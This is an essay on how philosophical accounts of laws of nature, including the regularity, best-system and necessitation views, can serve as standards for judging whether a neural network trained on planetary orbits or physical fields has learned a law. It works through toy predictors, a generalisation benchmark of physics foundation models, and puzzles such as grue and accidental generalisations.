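# Philosophical accounts of laws of nature as standards for judging whether a neural network has learned a physical law

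## What it could mean for a network to have learned a law

A law of nature is a regularity that is more than an accident. Copper conducts electricity, no signal travels faster than light, and any two masses attract each other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance between them. Most philosophers take facts like these to be laws, and most also think that being true is not enough to make something a law. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what else is required. Their disagreement now matters in practice because researchers train neural networks on records of physical motion and then ask whether a network has captured the law behind the record or only the record, and the answer depends partly on what one takes a law to be.

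### Laws and accidents

Philosophers usually introduce the dispute with two sentences, "All solid spheres of gold are less than a mile in diameter" and "All solid spheres of enriched uranium are less than a mile in diameter." Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), credits versions of the pair to Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel, and guesses that both sentences are true. A mile-wide sphere of enriched uranium would far exceed the critical mass, above which a chain reaction runs away, and would blow apart long before anyone finished building it. But no accepted physics rules out a gold sphere of that size, although the Earth does not hold enough gold to make one and perhaps no planet does. Philosophers call a true universal statement that is not a law, such as the gold sentence, an accidental generalisation.

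The two sentences have the same grammar and scope and use the same kinds of words, so none of these features can distinguish them. Mentioning a particular place doesn't distinguish accidents from laws either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* considers this idea, which seems to fit an accident such as everyone in a certain room being seated. But the gold sentence mentions no place, while Galileo's law of free fall, that bodies falling on Earth accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, mentions Earth.

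Karl Popper's example of the moa, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* retells, illustrates the problem more vividly. The moa was a large flightless bird of New Zealand, now extinct. If the longest-lived moa died at the age of n years, then "no moa lives beyond n years" is true of every moa. But suppose that shortly before this bird died, a hunter shot its healthy younger brother. If the hunter had missed, the brother would have lived beyond n years and the sentence would have been false.

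In *Laws of Nature* (2023), Tyler Hildebrand states the intuition that it is no accident that opposite charges attract, because under normal conditions they must. Philosophers who doubt that they must have to explain the difference between laws and accidents in some other way, or deny that there is one.

### A statement and a function

A neural network trained on physical data is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", write it as f: X → Y, from a space of inputs to a space of outputs. For a planet, the input is the list of positions so far and the output is the next position:

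rₙ₊₁ = f(rₙ, rₙ₋₁, …, r₀; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, often many millions of them, which start out random. Training compares each predicted position with the one in the recorded orbit and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The parameters are then fixed, and one can trace a whole orbit by feeding each prediction back in as input. Neither the training nor the prediction step includes an explicit term for force or mass.

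A law is a statement that can be true or false and has logical consequences for cases nobody has listed, whereas a function just returns an output for a given input. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, face a version of this mismatch when they compare networks with theories. Given data, a foundation model (a large network trained once and then adapted to many tasks) yields a predictive function. A theory of the domain describes the state behind the data, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the planets, so one cannot directly check whether the two are equal. "The network has learned the law" is therefore shorthand, and it needs a standard for which functions count.

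Li and colleagues think perfect prediction is not enough to show that a program has a model of what it predicts. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without error by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. It is less clear whether perfect prediction also falls short of learning a law, since on at least one account of laws, a law is nothing beyond what happens.

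### Three ways to predict a planet

Planetary orbits make a convenient test case because astronomers have predicted them in two different ways. Between 1609 and 1619, Johannes Kepler published three regularities. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. The square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of half the ellipse's long axis.

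Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, concerns force and leaves the shape of the orbit to follow from it. The force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Dividing by the planet's own mass gives its acceleration, GM/r² towards the Sun, with M for the Sun's mass. The planet's mass has dropped out. Given where a planet is and how fast it is moving, this fixes where it goes next. For one planet and a much heavier Sun, the closed orbits that result are Kepler's ellipses. The same formula also covers a comet that passes the Sun once and never returns, whose path is not an ellipse.

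Now take three programs. Each receives a planet's past positions at equal time steps and returns the next one.

The table stores every recorded position. Given the latest position, it finds the closest one from an earlier revolution and returns the position that followed it.

The ellipse program uses all the past points at once. With r and φ measured from the Sun, an ellipse has the equation r = p/(1 + e cos(φ − φ₀)), where p sets its size, e its elongation and φ₀ the direction of closest approach. Three exact positions are enough to determine these three numbers, and more positions help average out measurement errors. The program then moves along the curve until the line from the Sun has swept the same area as in each earlier step. It never uses a force or the mass of the Sun.

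The force program uses only the last two positions, r₀ and r₁. With no force acting, the planet would simply repeat its last displacement. The program computes the acceleration at the current distance, using a solar mass fixed in its code, and corrects for it:

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ − GM(Δt)² r₁/|r₁|³

Suppose the planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where GM is 1, and the time step is 0.2. If its last two positions were (0.98007, −0.19867) and (1, 0), the program returns (0.97993, 0.19867). The true position is (0.98007, 0.19867), so the error is a little over one part in ten thousand. A shorter time step would reduce it.

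The contrast between the last two programs comes from *From Kepler to Newton*, in which Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) train networks on simulated orbits and describe Keplerian and Newtonian world models. The table is a planetary version of the tic-tac-toe program. For a planet that has already completed many orbits, all three programs give nearly the same next position. They use very different methods, and it is a real question whether that difference matters.

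### What makes a law, and what shows that a model has it

It is easy to confuse the question of what makes inverse-square attraction a law in the world, rather than a huge coincidence, with the question of what would show that a particular program has captured the law. The first question would arise even if nobody had ever built a neural network.

Philosophers have long drawn a related distinction. Hildebrand separates scientific questions about laws from philosophical ones. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* distinguishes trying to complete "P is a law if and only if …" from finding out empirically which generalisations are true. The question about networks differs from both. When researchers generate the orbits with their own simulator, they know which formula produced the data but not what the network has learned. Still, one can hardly test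 whether a network has learned a law without some idea of what distinguishes a law from an accidental generalisation like the one about gold spheres.

Even when the candidate laws are fully known, the evidence about a model may not determine which one it has learned. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares inverse-square attraction with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance, both scaled to give an inward acceleration of 1 at radius 1. An object that starts at radius 1 with a sideways speed of 1 travels the same circle with the same timing under either law, so even an endless, noiseless recording of its motion is not enough to tell which law is at work.

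Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 distinguishes the two laws, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under inverse-square attraction and 2 under the spring-like force. Yuan and Liu calculate how quickly evidence accumulates when the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two laws are equally likely beforehand, a single reading at time 0.4 after release leads to the wrong choice about 25% of the time. Sixteen such releases reduce the error rate to 0.3%. With readings of the circular orbit, the error rate stays at 50% however many are taken.

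Yuan and Liu conclude that anyone who claims to have recovered a law must state a region of physical situations and an accuracy. On the circle alone, the two laws do not differ. Yuan and Liu also do not require the right formula, since they count two expressions as the same law if both give the same accelerations throughout the region. This is one way to close the gap between statements and functions, but not the only one. A philosopher who thinks that simplicity is part of what makes a law may well object that the choice of expression matters.

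### Predictions, internals and extrapolation

To judge whether a network has learned a law, researchers have examined its predictions, its internal computation, and how it extrapolates when they train it further on a little new data.

Predictions are the easiest to check. A researcher can run the network on orbits absent from its training data and measure how far its predicted positions are from the true ones. This test requires no assumptions about how the network works internally, but that also means networks that work very differently can get the same score.

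To study a network's internals, researchers record the numbers that pass between its layers and look for physical quantities among them. The common tool is the linear probe, a linear map fitted to compute a quantity such as force from those numbers. Li and colleagues emphasize internals because they think the heated arguments in the field are really about how systems work. They add that if an equally simple map can compute the quantity from the raw input, the network has not learned it, because it was already in the data. With the toy programs, one can read the source code. The force program has a line that computes an acceleration, the ellipse program has one for the elongation e, and the table has neither. Large networks have no such lines, and Vafa and colleagues doubt that a large network's internals are a reliable guide anyway, since what one finds there may not match how the model behaves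 on new data.

Their own proposal is to test how the network learns something new. Countless functions fit a handful of data points, so any learner has to favour some over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. Suppose a researcher takes a network trained on orbits and trains it a little further on a few examples of the force acting on a planet. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should predict the remaining forces according to Newton's formula. The general test repeats this with many small artificial datasets and checks whether the functions the network learns resemble those the theory allows. The analogy with the toy programs does not extend to this test, because the programs as described cannot learn a new task.

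### Four accounts and the tests they suggest

Four philosophical answers to the puzzle of the spheres each suggest a test for networks, but it is hard to derive a separate test from two others. David Armstrong held that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties, so that being uranium necessitates being less than a mile across and being gold does not. If necessitation affects a predictor's task at all, it does so through what happens and what would have happened, which other accounts already cover. Van Fraassen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that there are no laws.

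- On the regularity account, a law is a true, universal, contingent generalisation and nothing further. The matching test is accuracy over the whole domain, including orbits unlike any in the training data.
- On the best-system account, the laws are the axioms and theorems of the true system that best combines simplicity with strength, where strength is how much the system says about the world. This suggests measuring how short a description of the data the predictor allows, counting both the predictor itself and the errors it leaves to be corrected.
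- On counterfactual accounts, Marc Lange's among them, laws are the truths that would still have held if things had been otherwise. One would then question the network about cases that never occurred, such as a planet started at twice the distance, or about worlds with a different law, where Wang and Priye (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, warn that a learned model may go on applying the law from its training data.
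- On invariance accounts, a law is a relation that continues to hold under a stated class of changes, either interventions on its variables or changes of viewpoint such as a rotation of the axes. To test for this, one makes the changes and checks whether the network's outputs change as the law requires.

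## Laws as exceptionless regularities, and the test of accuracy

Norman Swartz, who defends the regularity account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives five conditions that together are supposed to make a statement a law. A law is a factual truth, not a logical one like "every number has a double". It is true at every time and place. It contains no proper names, so nothing about the Fraser River or Earth can be a law. It is universal or statistical in form, which rules out "stars exist". And it is conditional, a claim that whatever is of one kind is also of another. Swartz notes that philosophers who believe in natural necessity also accept all five conditions but don't think they are enough.

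In symbols, the simplest case is

∀x (Fx → Gx)

or "everything that is F is G". Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, sets out the view in this way before attacking it, and adds that F and G must be purely qualitative, meaning that they describe properties without reference to a particular place or time. His examples come from Carl Hempel: all metals conduct electricity, and all robins' eggs are greenish blue.

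Kepler's first law, read as a statement about the Sun's planets, breaks the rule against names because it refers to the Sun. Newton's law of gravitation contains no names, but it isn't quite true, since Mercury's ellipse turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Swartz therefore distinguishes laws of nature from the laws that scientists write down, most of which are approximations. A simulation that computes orbits from Newton's formula follows it exactly apart from numerical error, which is one reason simulated orbits make a cleaner test than real ones.

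The account is usually named after David Hume. Swartz thinks this is a historical mistake, because Hume believed that laws were in some sense necessary and was baffled about how anyone could know this. Later empiricists dropped the necessity. Ayer (1956) argued in *What is a law of nature?* that the difference between laws and accidents lies in people's attitudes. People treat a generalisation as a law when they are willing to reason from it about unobserved and merely possible cases. Dretske compares this to the difference between a shim and a sliver of wood. A sliver becomes a shim when someone uses it to level a table, without any change in the wood itself.

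The main argument for the account is that it posits nothing beyond what happens. Swartz argues that experiments can show that a regularity is widespread, but no experiment could show that it flows from an underlying necessity. Explanation does not seem to need necessity either. For thousands of years, people explained cracked castings by rapid cooling without any concept of such necessity. Swartz also gives the example of Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. When paper money becomes nearly worthless, people hoard gold because it keeps its value, and nobody supposes that Gresham's law forces them to. Swartz thinks we should see the laws of physics in the same way, as descriptions that are true because of what happens and do not make it happen.

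### A tolerance for every case

If a law is a generalisation without exceptions, a network that has learned it should make no exceptions either. Let D be the domain, f(x) the network's prediction for case x, and y(x) what actually happens. The test is then

|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since computers round their numbers.

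Researchers usually report an average error instead, but a network can have a low average error and still fail the test. Suppose a network's predicted positions are off by 0.0001 on 999 orbits out of a thousand and by 0.1 on the remaining one. The average error is 0.0002, which is well within a tolerance of 0.001. The network still fails, because its error on one orbit is a hundred times the tolerance and a single counterexample makes a generalisation false.

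Nobody can check every case directly. If a researcher draws 3,000 orbits at random and the network stays within tolerance on all of them, she can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for orbits drawn in the same way. She could instead cover the domain with a grid. A planet moving in a plane has two coordinates of position and two of velocity, so a hundred values of each make 100 million cases, and she would still have to prove that the error cannot rise sharply between grid points. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise the same difficulty for any account of a network that considers only inputs and outputs. The input space is too large to check case by case, so such an account either omits regions or groups cases together, and it is unreliable for inputs unlike those already tried.

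Two cases need a modified test. The first is a statistical law. Half the atoms in a sample of radium decay within about 1,600 years, but no program could predict which half, so the test would compare predicted frequencies with actual ones. The second is chaotic motion, where tiny errors grow so fast that even the predictions of a program with the correct equation soon diverge from the true path. In that case, it is fairer to apply the tolerance to single steps than to a long forecast.

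### The no-miracles argument for networks

Since the full test can't be carried out, a researcher has to argue from success on some cases to a conclusion about the rest. A well-known argument of this kind, associated with Hilary Putnam, concerns scientific theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt it to neural networks, which they think function like theories because they condense data and then predict new cases. Their version runs roughly as follows.

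1. Some networks are extraordinarily good at predicting cases they were not trained on.
2. If their internal variables and computations did not at least roughly correspond to the things and laws behind the data, this success would be a miracle.
3. Given a choice between a straightforward explanation and a miracle, one should prefer the straightforward explanation.
4. So these networks contain approximately true theories, and their internal variables stand for real things.

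As it stands, the argument overlooks how rare true theories may be, although something like it is probably why most people trust an accurate model. Imagine 10,000 candidate networks, of which 100 have captured the law. Suppose that 95% of those 100 predict well, and that 10% of the other 9,900 do too. Of the networks that predict well, 95 have captured the law and 990 have not, so the share that have is only about 9%.

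Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann have repaired the argument for scientific theories by including the proportion of theories in a field that succeed. Their repair works only if wrong theories seldom succeed. If 30% of all networks predict well, and the rates are still 95% for networks that have captured the law and 10% for those that haven't, then about 24% of all networks have captured the law, as have about three in four of those that predict well.

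That is doubtful for planets. The ellipse program from the previous section predicts bound orbits very well without using any force. A prediction can also succeed with a false rule among its premises. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out where to look for an unseen planet that was disturbing Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune close to the place he gave. His starting assumptions included the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, which suggested that the new planet was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. Neptune is only about one and a half times as far.

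Van Fraassen replies differently to the original argument. He says that successful theories are no more miraculous than surviving species, because scientists discard the failures. This fits networks even better than theories, since training consists of adjusting a network until its errors are small. Defenders answer that selection explains why the networks in use are accurate, but not what makes a particular network accurate. That seems right, but explaining a particular network's accuracy need not involve the law, just as the table of stored positions is accurate because it stores the positions.

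*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a weaker conclusion than the same philosophers drew in an earlier version of the argument. They had argued that predictive success is evidence of representations inside a network. They now argue only for "quasi-representations", states that would count as representations if they were also about something, and their example is GraphCast, a network that forecasts the weather. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it is further from what a researcher would want to know, since a state that tracks a planet's elongation e would presumably qualify as readily as one that tracks the force.

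### Accidents and empty domains

Even if a researcher could complete the full test, accuracy in every case might not amount to having the law. The gold spheres and the moa show that some true generalisations look like accidents. Swartz adds the sentence "No river is constituted of cola", which meets all five of his conditions. If it is a law, a river of cola is physically impossible, yet making one would seem to take only a great deal of money.

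A stricter rule against names would still not exclude every accidental regularity. In *The Nature of Laws*, Tooley (1977) considers Smith's garden, where all the fruit are apples. We can replace Smith's name with a property P so complicated that only this garden happens to have it. "All fruit in any garden with property P are apples" is then true, universal and free of names, but it still doesn't look like a law.

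Swartz accepts this consequence. For a regularity theorist, "physically impossible" just means "never happens, anywhere", and the river of cola is impossible only in that sense. The position is consistent, but it erases a distinction that most people want to keep, between projects that merely fail and projects that could not have succeeded. If a meteor had destroyed all life on Earth in 1900, and there had been no intelligent life elsewhere, nobody would ever have built a powered aeroplane, so on this view powered flight would have been physically impossible.

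The same accidents can occur in data. In a simulated universe where every star happens to have the Sun's mass, the statement "Every planet accelerates at GM/r², with M equal to 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms" is true without exception and refers to no particular object. The force program, which has the Sun's mass fixed in its code, would pass the accuracy test perfectly but fail on any heavier star. So would a table large enough to hold every position that any planet ever occupies. A researcher could add a heavier star to the simulation, but the original universe never contained one, so a strict regularity theorist has no reason to care about that case.

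Generalisations about things that don't exist cause a related problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that all plaid pandas weigh five pounds, which is true because there are no plaid pandas. One can't simply exclude such empty truths, because Newton's first law concerns bodies with no force acting on them, and there are no such bodies. The best-system account admits only the empty truths that belong to the best summary. The same problem arises when testing a network, because an empty part of the domain contributes no errors. If no two planets in a record collide, a network that predicts that colliding planets merge and one that predicts that they pass through each other are equally accurate about collisions.

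### Orbits that fit two laws

Accuracy so far also doesn't establish that a generalization will hold in the future, as Nelson Goodman showed with the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If every emerald examined before that date is green, every one is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the first implies that emeralds first examined later are green and the second implies that they are blue.

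In an orbit version, using units where GM is 1, law A is the usual law, with an acceleration of 1/r² towards the Sun. Law B is the same until time T, when the acceleration drops to half, 1/(2r²). A planet circling at radius 1 has a speed of 1. At time T it is at (1, 0), moving in the y direction. One unit of time later, under law A, it is at (0.540, 0.841), still on the circle. Under law B, a speed of 1 is now exactly the escape speed, so the planet follows a parabola and is at (0.783, 0.932). When the planet would be back at (1, 0) under law A, it is 3.7 units from the Sun under law B and still receding. Observations from before T fit both laws without any error, however many there are and however precise they are.

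The fact that law B mentions a date is not enough to reject it, because whether it mentions one depends on the vocabulary. Define a body's "schmass" as its mass until T and half its mass afterwards. In terms of schmass, law B gives the acceleration as G times the Sun's schmass divided by r², with no date, while law A needs an extra clause about what happens after T. Requiring laws to contain only qualitative predicates does not decide between the two laws, because someone who grew up with "schmass" would consider it qualitative.

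Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that observed instances support conclusions about unobserved ones, and he tied whether a generalisation is a law to whether its instances support it in this way. He explained that "green" is projectible because it is entrenched, which means that people have used it successfully in past predictions and have not used "grue". This describes scientific practice well enough, but it is less clear why a community's linguistic habits should be a guide to how planets behave.

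A network that does not receive time as an input cannot follow law B, but it can follow a law that changes with distance. Suppose all the training orbits lie between radius 0.5 and radius 2. Inverse-square attraction fits them, and so does a law C that is identical up to radius 2 but gives 2/r³ beyond it. Both laws give 1/4 at radius 2, but at radius 4 the inverse-square law gives 1/16 and law C gives 1/32. A network that follows law C has no more error than one that follows Newton's law, either on the training orbits or on held-out orbits from the same range. The network's inductive bias determines which law it learns, and only tests on orbits that extend beyond radius 2 can show which one it learned.

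### A benchmark of universal scope

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a large test of this kind. It examines networks that forecast physical fields, such as the height of a wave or the swirl of a fluid at each point of a square. The networks' developers hope that one network can handle many equations. The benchmark covers eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, chemical reactions that spread and form patterns, and turbulent or chaotic flows.

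For each kind, the researchers varied the complexity of the starting field (for instance, from one to five bumps in the initial wave) and the time between successive frames, each in five steps. This gave 25 test regimes. The networks trained on only three of them, which paired simple fields with short gaps between frames, medium fields with medium gaps, and complex fields with long gaps. The outermost steps on both scales lay outside the training range. Each network received five frames and predicted the next ten, and then five more.

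Chu and colleagues repeated this for five architectures, each in four variants (one trained from scratch and three sizes of pretrained model), and for three training mixtures that leaned towards simple regimes, towards complex ones, or towards neither. They measured error over five forecasting horizons, for a total of 60,000 measurements. The error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true field, so a forecast of zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

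With the balanced mixture, the average results over ten frames were as follows.

| Test regimes | Average error | Average ratio to the same model's error on familiar regimes |
|---|---|---|
| The three seen in training | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 0.282 | 2.57 |
| Starting field out of range | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| Time between frames out of range | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both out of range | 0.419 | 4.75 |

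The second row is perhaps the most telling, because the error is higher even though these regimes only combine familiar ingredients in a new way. Changing the time between frames raises the error most, although the equation stays the same and only the sampling rate differs. For waves, out-of-range gaps raised the error to around nine times its familiar level. The networks aren't given the size of the gap and have to infer it from five frames, so some of these failures may come from misjudging it.

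A test with a fixed tolerance depends on the errors themselves, and the ratios look worse than the errors because some errors on familiar regimes are tiny. On the easiest dynamics, a model of a spreading population, the median error on familiar regimes was 0.011, so even a sevenfold increase leaves a decent forecast. One network, however, had an error of 1.33 on waves in regimes it had trained on, which is worse than predicting nothing at all. The ratios can also mislead about the effect of training data. Moving from the simple mixture to the complex one raised the average ratio for out-of-range time gaps from 4.33 to 4.98, although the error itself fell slightly, from 0.436 to 0.424.

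Neither pretraining nor larger size reliably improved the forecasts. Among models of equal size, pretraining made the forecasts worse in 37.5% of the 40 pairings of architecture and dynamics. The largest of the three model sizes did best in 23 of the 40 pairings, but a quarter of the results for medium and large models were worse than the small model's. The error on the first frame had almost no correlation (0.04) with how much the error then grew.

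Chu and colleagues conclude that these networks are "conditional rather than universal generalists". By the standard of the regularity account, the networks fall further short, because their average error is above 20% even on familiar regimes, which exceeds any tolerance a physicist would accept. Even a low average error could not establish exceptionless accuracy, because it is taken over many trajectories. The benchmark can refute a claim to universal scope, and it does so for all five architectures, but as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show what the networks have learned instead.

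### Adding necessity

Many philosophers think accidents and grue show that the regularity account is missing something. Armstrong proposed adding a relation of necessitation, written N(F,G), from which the regularity that Fs are Gs is supposed to follow. Dretske and Tooley put forward similar proposals in the 1970s. Armstrong thought the issue was important well beyond the philosophy of science because it bears on how anyone can infer the unobserved from the observed. His view also offers a reply to Goodman, since he denied that every predicate corresponds to a real property, and "grue" is a good candidate for one that doesn't. Tim Maudlin also holds that laws govern events, but he considers them a basic ingredient of the world and thinks it is a mistake to look for what they consist in.

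Van Fraassen posed two problems for the relation N: saying which relation it is (the identification problem) and explaining why its holding between F and G guarantees that Fs are Gs (the inference problem). It is hard to solve both at once. David Lewis had already objected that calling the relation "necessitation" does not make it necessitate anything, just as being named Armstrong does not give a man strong arms. Armstrong eventually answered that N is causation, holding between types of event instead of single events. This identifies the relation, but causation between types may be no better understood than laws were. Maudlin's view avoids the identification problem by declining to analyse laws, but it leaves them unexplained.

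Supporters of necessity have some striking examples. Tooley imagines a world with ten kinds of particle, and so 55 kinds of two-particle interaction. Physicists there have found laws for 54 of them, but the last, between kinds X and Y, never occurs. It seems that there could still be a law about what would happen if X and Y particles met, even though nothing that ever happens settles what it is. Maudlin's example is an empty, flat space-time, which is possible under both general relativity and a rival theory of gravity. Humeans reply that these examples do not describe pairs of different worlds. On the shared Humean position, as Dewar and Weatherall (2026) describe it, two worlds with the same local events have the same laws.

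If the supporters of necessity are right, however, it becomes hard to see how anyone could find out what the laws are. Earman and Roberts (2005), in *Contact with the Nomic*, compare two theories:

T: L is a law, and X.
T*: L is true but not a law, and X.

Suppose two theories, T and T*, agree on everything except that one regularity is a law under T and merely true under T*. If lawhood is something over and above events, then for any world where T is true there is another, with exactly the same observable events, where T* is true. Any observation is equally probable under both theories, so no evidence can favour either. Maxwell's four equations of electromagnetism are an example. Two of them describe how the fields change over time, and they guarantee that if the other two hold at one moment, they always hold. No measurement could settle whether all four are laws or only the two that describe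 change are, with the others true because of how the fields happened to start out.

Hildebrand, in *Empiricism, Natural Regularity, and Necessity*, disagrees about the evidence. He argues that observed regularities strongly support governing laws, presumably because so much order would be surprising without them. This may be a good reason to believe that something governs the world, but it helps less in deciding whether a particular statement L is a law. A theory on which L is an accident can still include other laws that explain the order, as in the Maxwell example.

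Much the same argument applies to networks. Suppose one simulator computes each planet's position from Newton's formula, and another plays back a file of positions that the first produced. The formula governs the output of only the first simulator. Yet a network trained on either output receives the same numbers, ends up with the same parameters if it starts from the same ones, and gets the same score on every test drawn from the record. The necessity view therefore adds no test. Only the first simulator can produce an orbit that isn't in the file, but such an orbit concerns what would have happened, and one can test a network on it without deciding whether necessity explains the answer.

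Ronald Giere, like van Fraassen, denies that there are laws. He argues that the generalisations people call laws are mostly not true, and that the concept is a leftover from the history of science. Van Fraassen's standard for a theory is empirical adequacy, which requires all its claims about observable things, past and future, to be true, whether or not anyone observes them. He argues that believing more than this brings no additional risk of being shown wrong and therefore no real gain. A network that outputs planetary positions predicts only observable things, so for such a network empirical adequacy and the accuracy test are the same condition, and van Fraassen would not ask whether anything inside the network corresponds to a force.

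## Laws as the best summary of the facts: simplicity against strength

A regularity theorist checks each generalisation separately for exceptions. The American philosopher David Lewis agreed that nothing lies behind the regularities, but he thought one could tell laws from accidents only by considering all the truths together. On his view, a generalisation is a law if it belongs to the best overall summary of what happens. John Stuart Mill proposed a version of this idea in 1843 and Frank Ramsey another in 1928, so it is often called the Mill-Ramsey-Lewis account.

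### A competition between true systems

Lewis compared the collection of all particular facts, past, present and future, to a mosaic. These facts are where each thing is at each moment and what its mass and charge are. A deductive system is a set of sentences about the mosaic that includes everything those sentences logically imply. The axioms are the sentences the system starts from, and the theorems are whatever follows from them. Lewis considered only systems in which every sentence is true, so one false theorem disqualifies a system.

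The systems that remain differ in strength and simplicity. Lewis measured strength by how many possibilities a system excludes. "Some planets move" excludes very little, while a list of every planet's position at every moment excludes almost everything. A system is simpler, roughly, the fewer and shorter its axioms are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a system with every truth as an axiom is as strong as possible but not at all simple, while a system whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 4 is simple but gives no information about the world. The best system is the one that best balances strength and simplicity, and the laws are the regularities among its axioms and theorems.

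Sider, in *Accept no substitutes*, describes the choice of the best system as a competition, but nobody has to hold it, because systems are abstract objects that have their strength and simplicity whether or not anyone thinks of them. Someone does have to decide how to score them. Lewis took the scoring from scientific practice, which raises the worry that the laws would be different if scientists had different tastes. He hoped, without much argument, that one system would be so far ahead that it would win under any reasonable scoring. He first said that if several systems tied, the laws would be whatever those systems share, and later said that there would be no laws.

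The account handles the two spheres well. Quantum theory is a good candidate for the best system, and together with truths about the nature of uranium it probably implies that no mile-wide sphere of uranium exists. The sentence about uranium is then a theorem and needs no axiom of its own. The system does not imply the sentence about gold. Adding that sentence as an axiom would make the system longer and contribute only one uninteresting fact.

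It also separates the empty truths that are laws from those that are not. Newton's first law is included because it follows from the second law, F = ma, when F is zero. The sentence about plaid pandas is left out because it doesn't follow from anything in the system and would add nothing to it.

Some laws give only chances, and for these Lewis added a third virtue, fit. A system fits better the higher the probability it gives to what actually happened. Loewer (2007), in *Laws and Natural Properties*, gives the example of twenty coin tosses with sixteen heads and four tails. If the chance of heads is 0.8 on every toss, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 22,000. If the chance is 0.5, the probability is about 1 in a million, so the first hypothesis fits about 47 times better. A list of all twenty results would be stronger than either hypothesis, but it is longer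 and would grow with every further toss.

### Kepler's laws as theorems

Because theorems count as laws too, Kepler's laws don't have to compete with Newton's. For a circular orbit the derivation takes two lines. A planet moving at speed v on a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. Newton's law of gravitation gives the same acceleration as GM/r², so v² = GM/r. The period T is 2πr/v, and therefore

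T² = (4π²/GM) r³

which is Kepler's third law for circles. The proof for ellipses is longer but uses no further physics. Kepler's laws are thus derived laws, while Newton's law of gravitation, if we pretend for the moment that it is exactly true, is a fundamental one.

Newton's law implies that if a light body is bound to a much heavier one and no other force acts on it, it moves on an ellipse. But no law implies that the Sun has eight planets, or that they are bound to it. The planets don't move on exact ellipses, because they also attract each other.

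Kepler's laws would be weaker axioms than Newton's law of gravitation. The constant in front of r³ in Kepler's third law depends on the central mass, so it has one value for the Sun's planets and another for Jupiter's moons, and Kepler's laws do not explain why. They also do not cover tides, falling apples or comets that pass the Sun only once. Newton's law covers all of these with one constant and the masses of the bodies.

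On Lewis's account, then, the ellipse program, or a network that works in the same way, has learned a law. But it has not learned the more fundamental law from which that one follows, so it cannot predict the fundamental law's other consequences, such as the path of the comet. There can therefore be good reason to conclude that a network has learned a law but not the fundamental one.

### One rule or a patchwork

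Under the best-system account, a network has learned a law only if one compact set of rules yields the network's predictions across the whole domain. A patchwork of local rules doesn't qualify, even if each one is accurate.

Suppose a program has to return the acceleration 1/r² between radius 0.5 and radius 2, and it uses a patchwork of straight-line segments instead of the formula. It needs about 29 segments, each with its own endpoints, to stay within 0.001 of the true value, and about 92 to stay within 0.0001. The patchwork gets longer as the required accuracy rises, while the formula stays the same length. The patchwork also gives no values beyond radius 2 without new segments.

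Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a patchwork of flat pieces joined at their edges, but it may still capture a law. If the pieces follow 1/r² closely everywhere, then "1/r², with small errors" is a short and nearly complete description of what the network does.

Whether a network passes therefore depends heavily on what one counts as its "system". If the system is the weights, the millions of numbers fixed in training, almost every network fails. Weights also vary in ways unrelated to physics. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, gives a different list of numbers that produces exactly the same predictions.

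If the system is the function the network computes, the network's size no longer matters. A network with ten million weights that returns exactly what the one-line force program returns computes the same function. But a function has a length only when it is written down, and the shortest way to write it may be hard to find.

Researchers often look for a learned law by symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits the network's outputs. If the formula itself counts as the system, it is almost certain to be simple, because the search considers only short formulas. But it may be true of the network only for the inputs in the sample. Vafa and colleagues recovered different force laws from the same network.

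The fairest approach is probably to judge the function the network computes, treat the formula as a candidate summary of it, and count a description of the formula's errors as part of the summary's length. If the formula misses the network's outputs by 10%, describing those errors may take as much space as a table of the outputs.

### Everything is F

Lewis himself found the most serious difficulty for his account. How simple a system is depends on the words available for stating it. Let F be a predicate that applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. Then take the single axiom

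∀x Fx

or "everything is F". It is true, and hardly any axiom could be shorter. It is also as strong as a sentence can be, because it excludes every possible world except ours. It therefore wins the competition, and every truth follows from it in the sense that no world where it holds lacks that truth. The sentence about gold spheres becomes a law, along with everything else.

The same trick works in programming. If a language has a one-letter command for "play back the recorded orbits", the shortest program for predicting the planets is one letter long, because the table of orbits is part of the language's definition.

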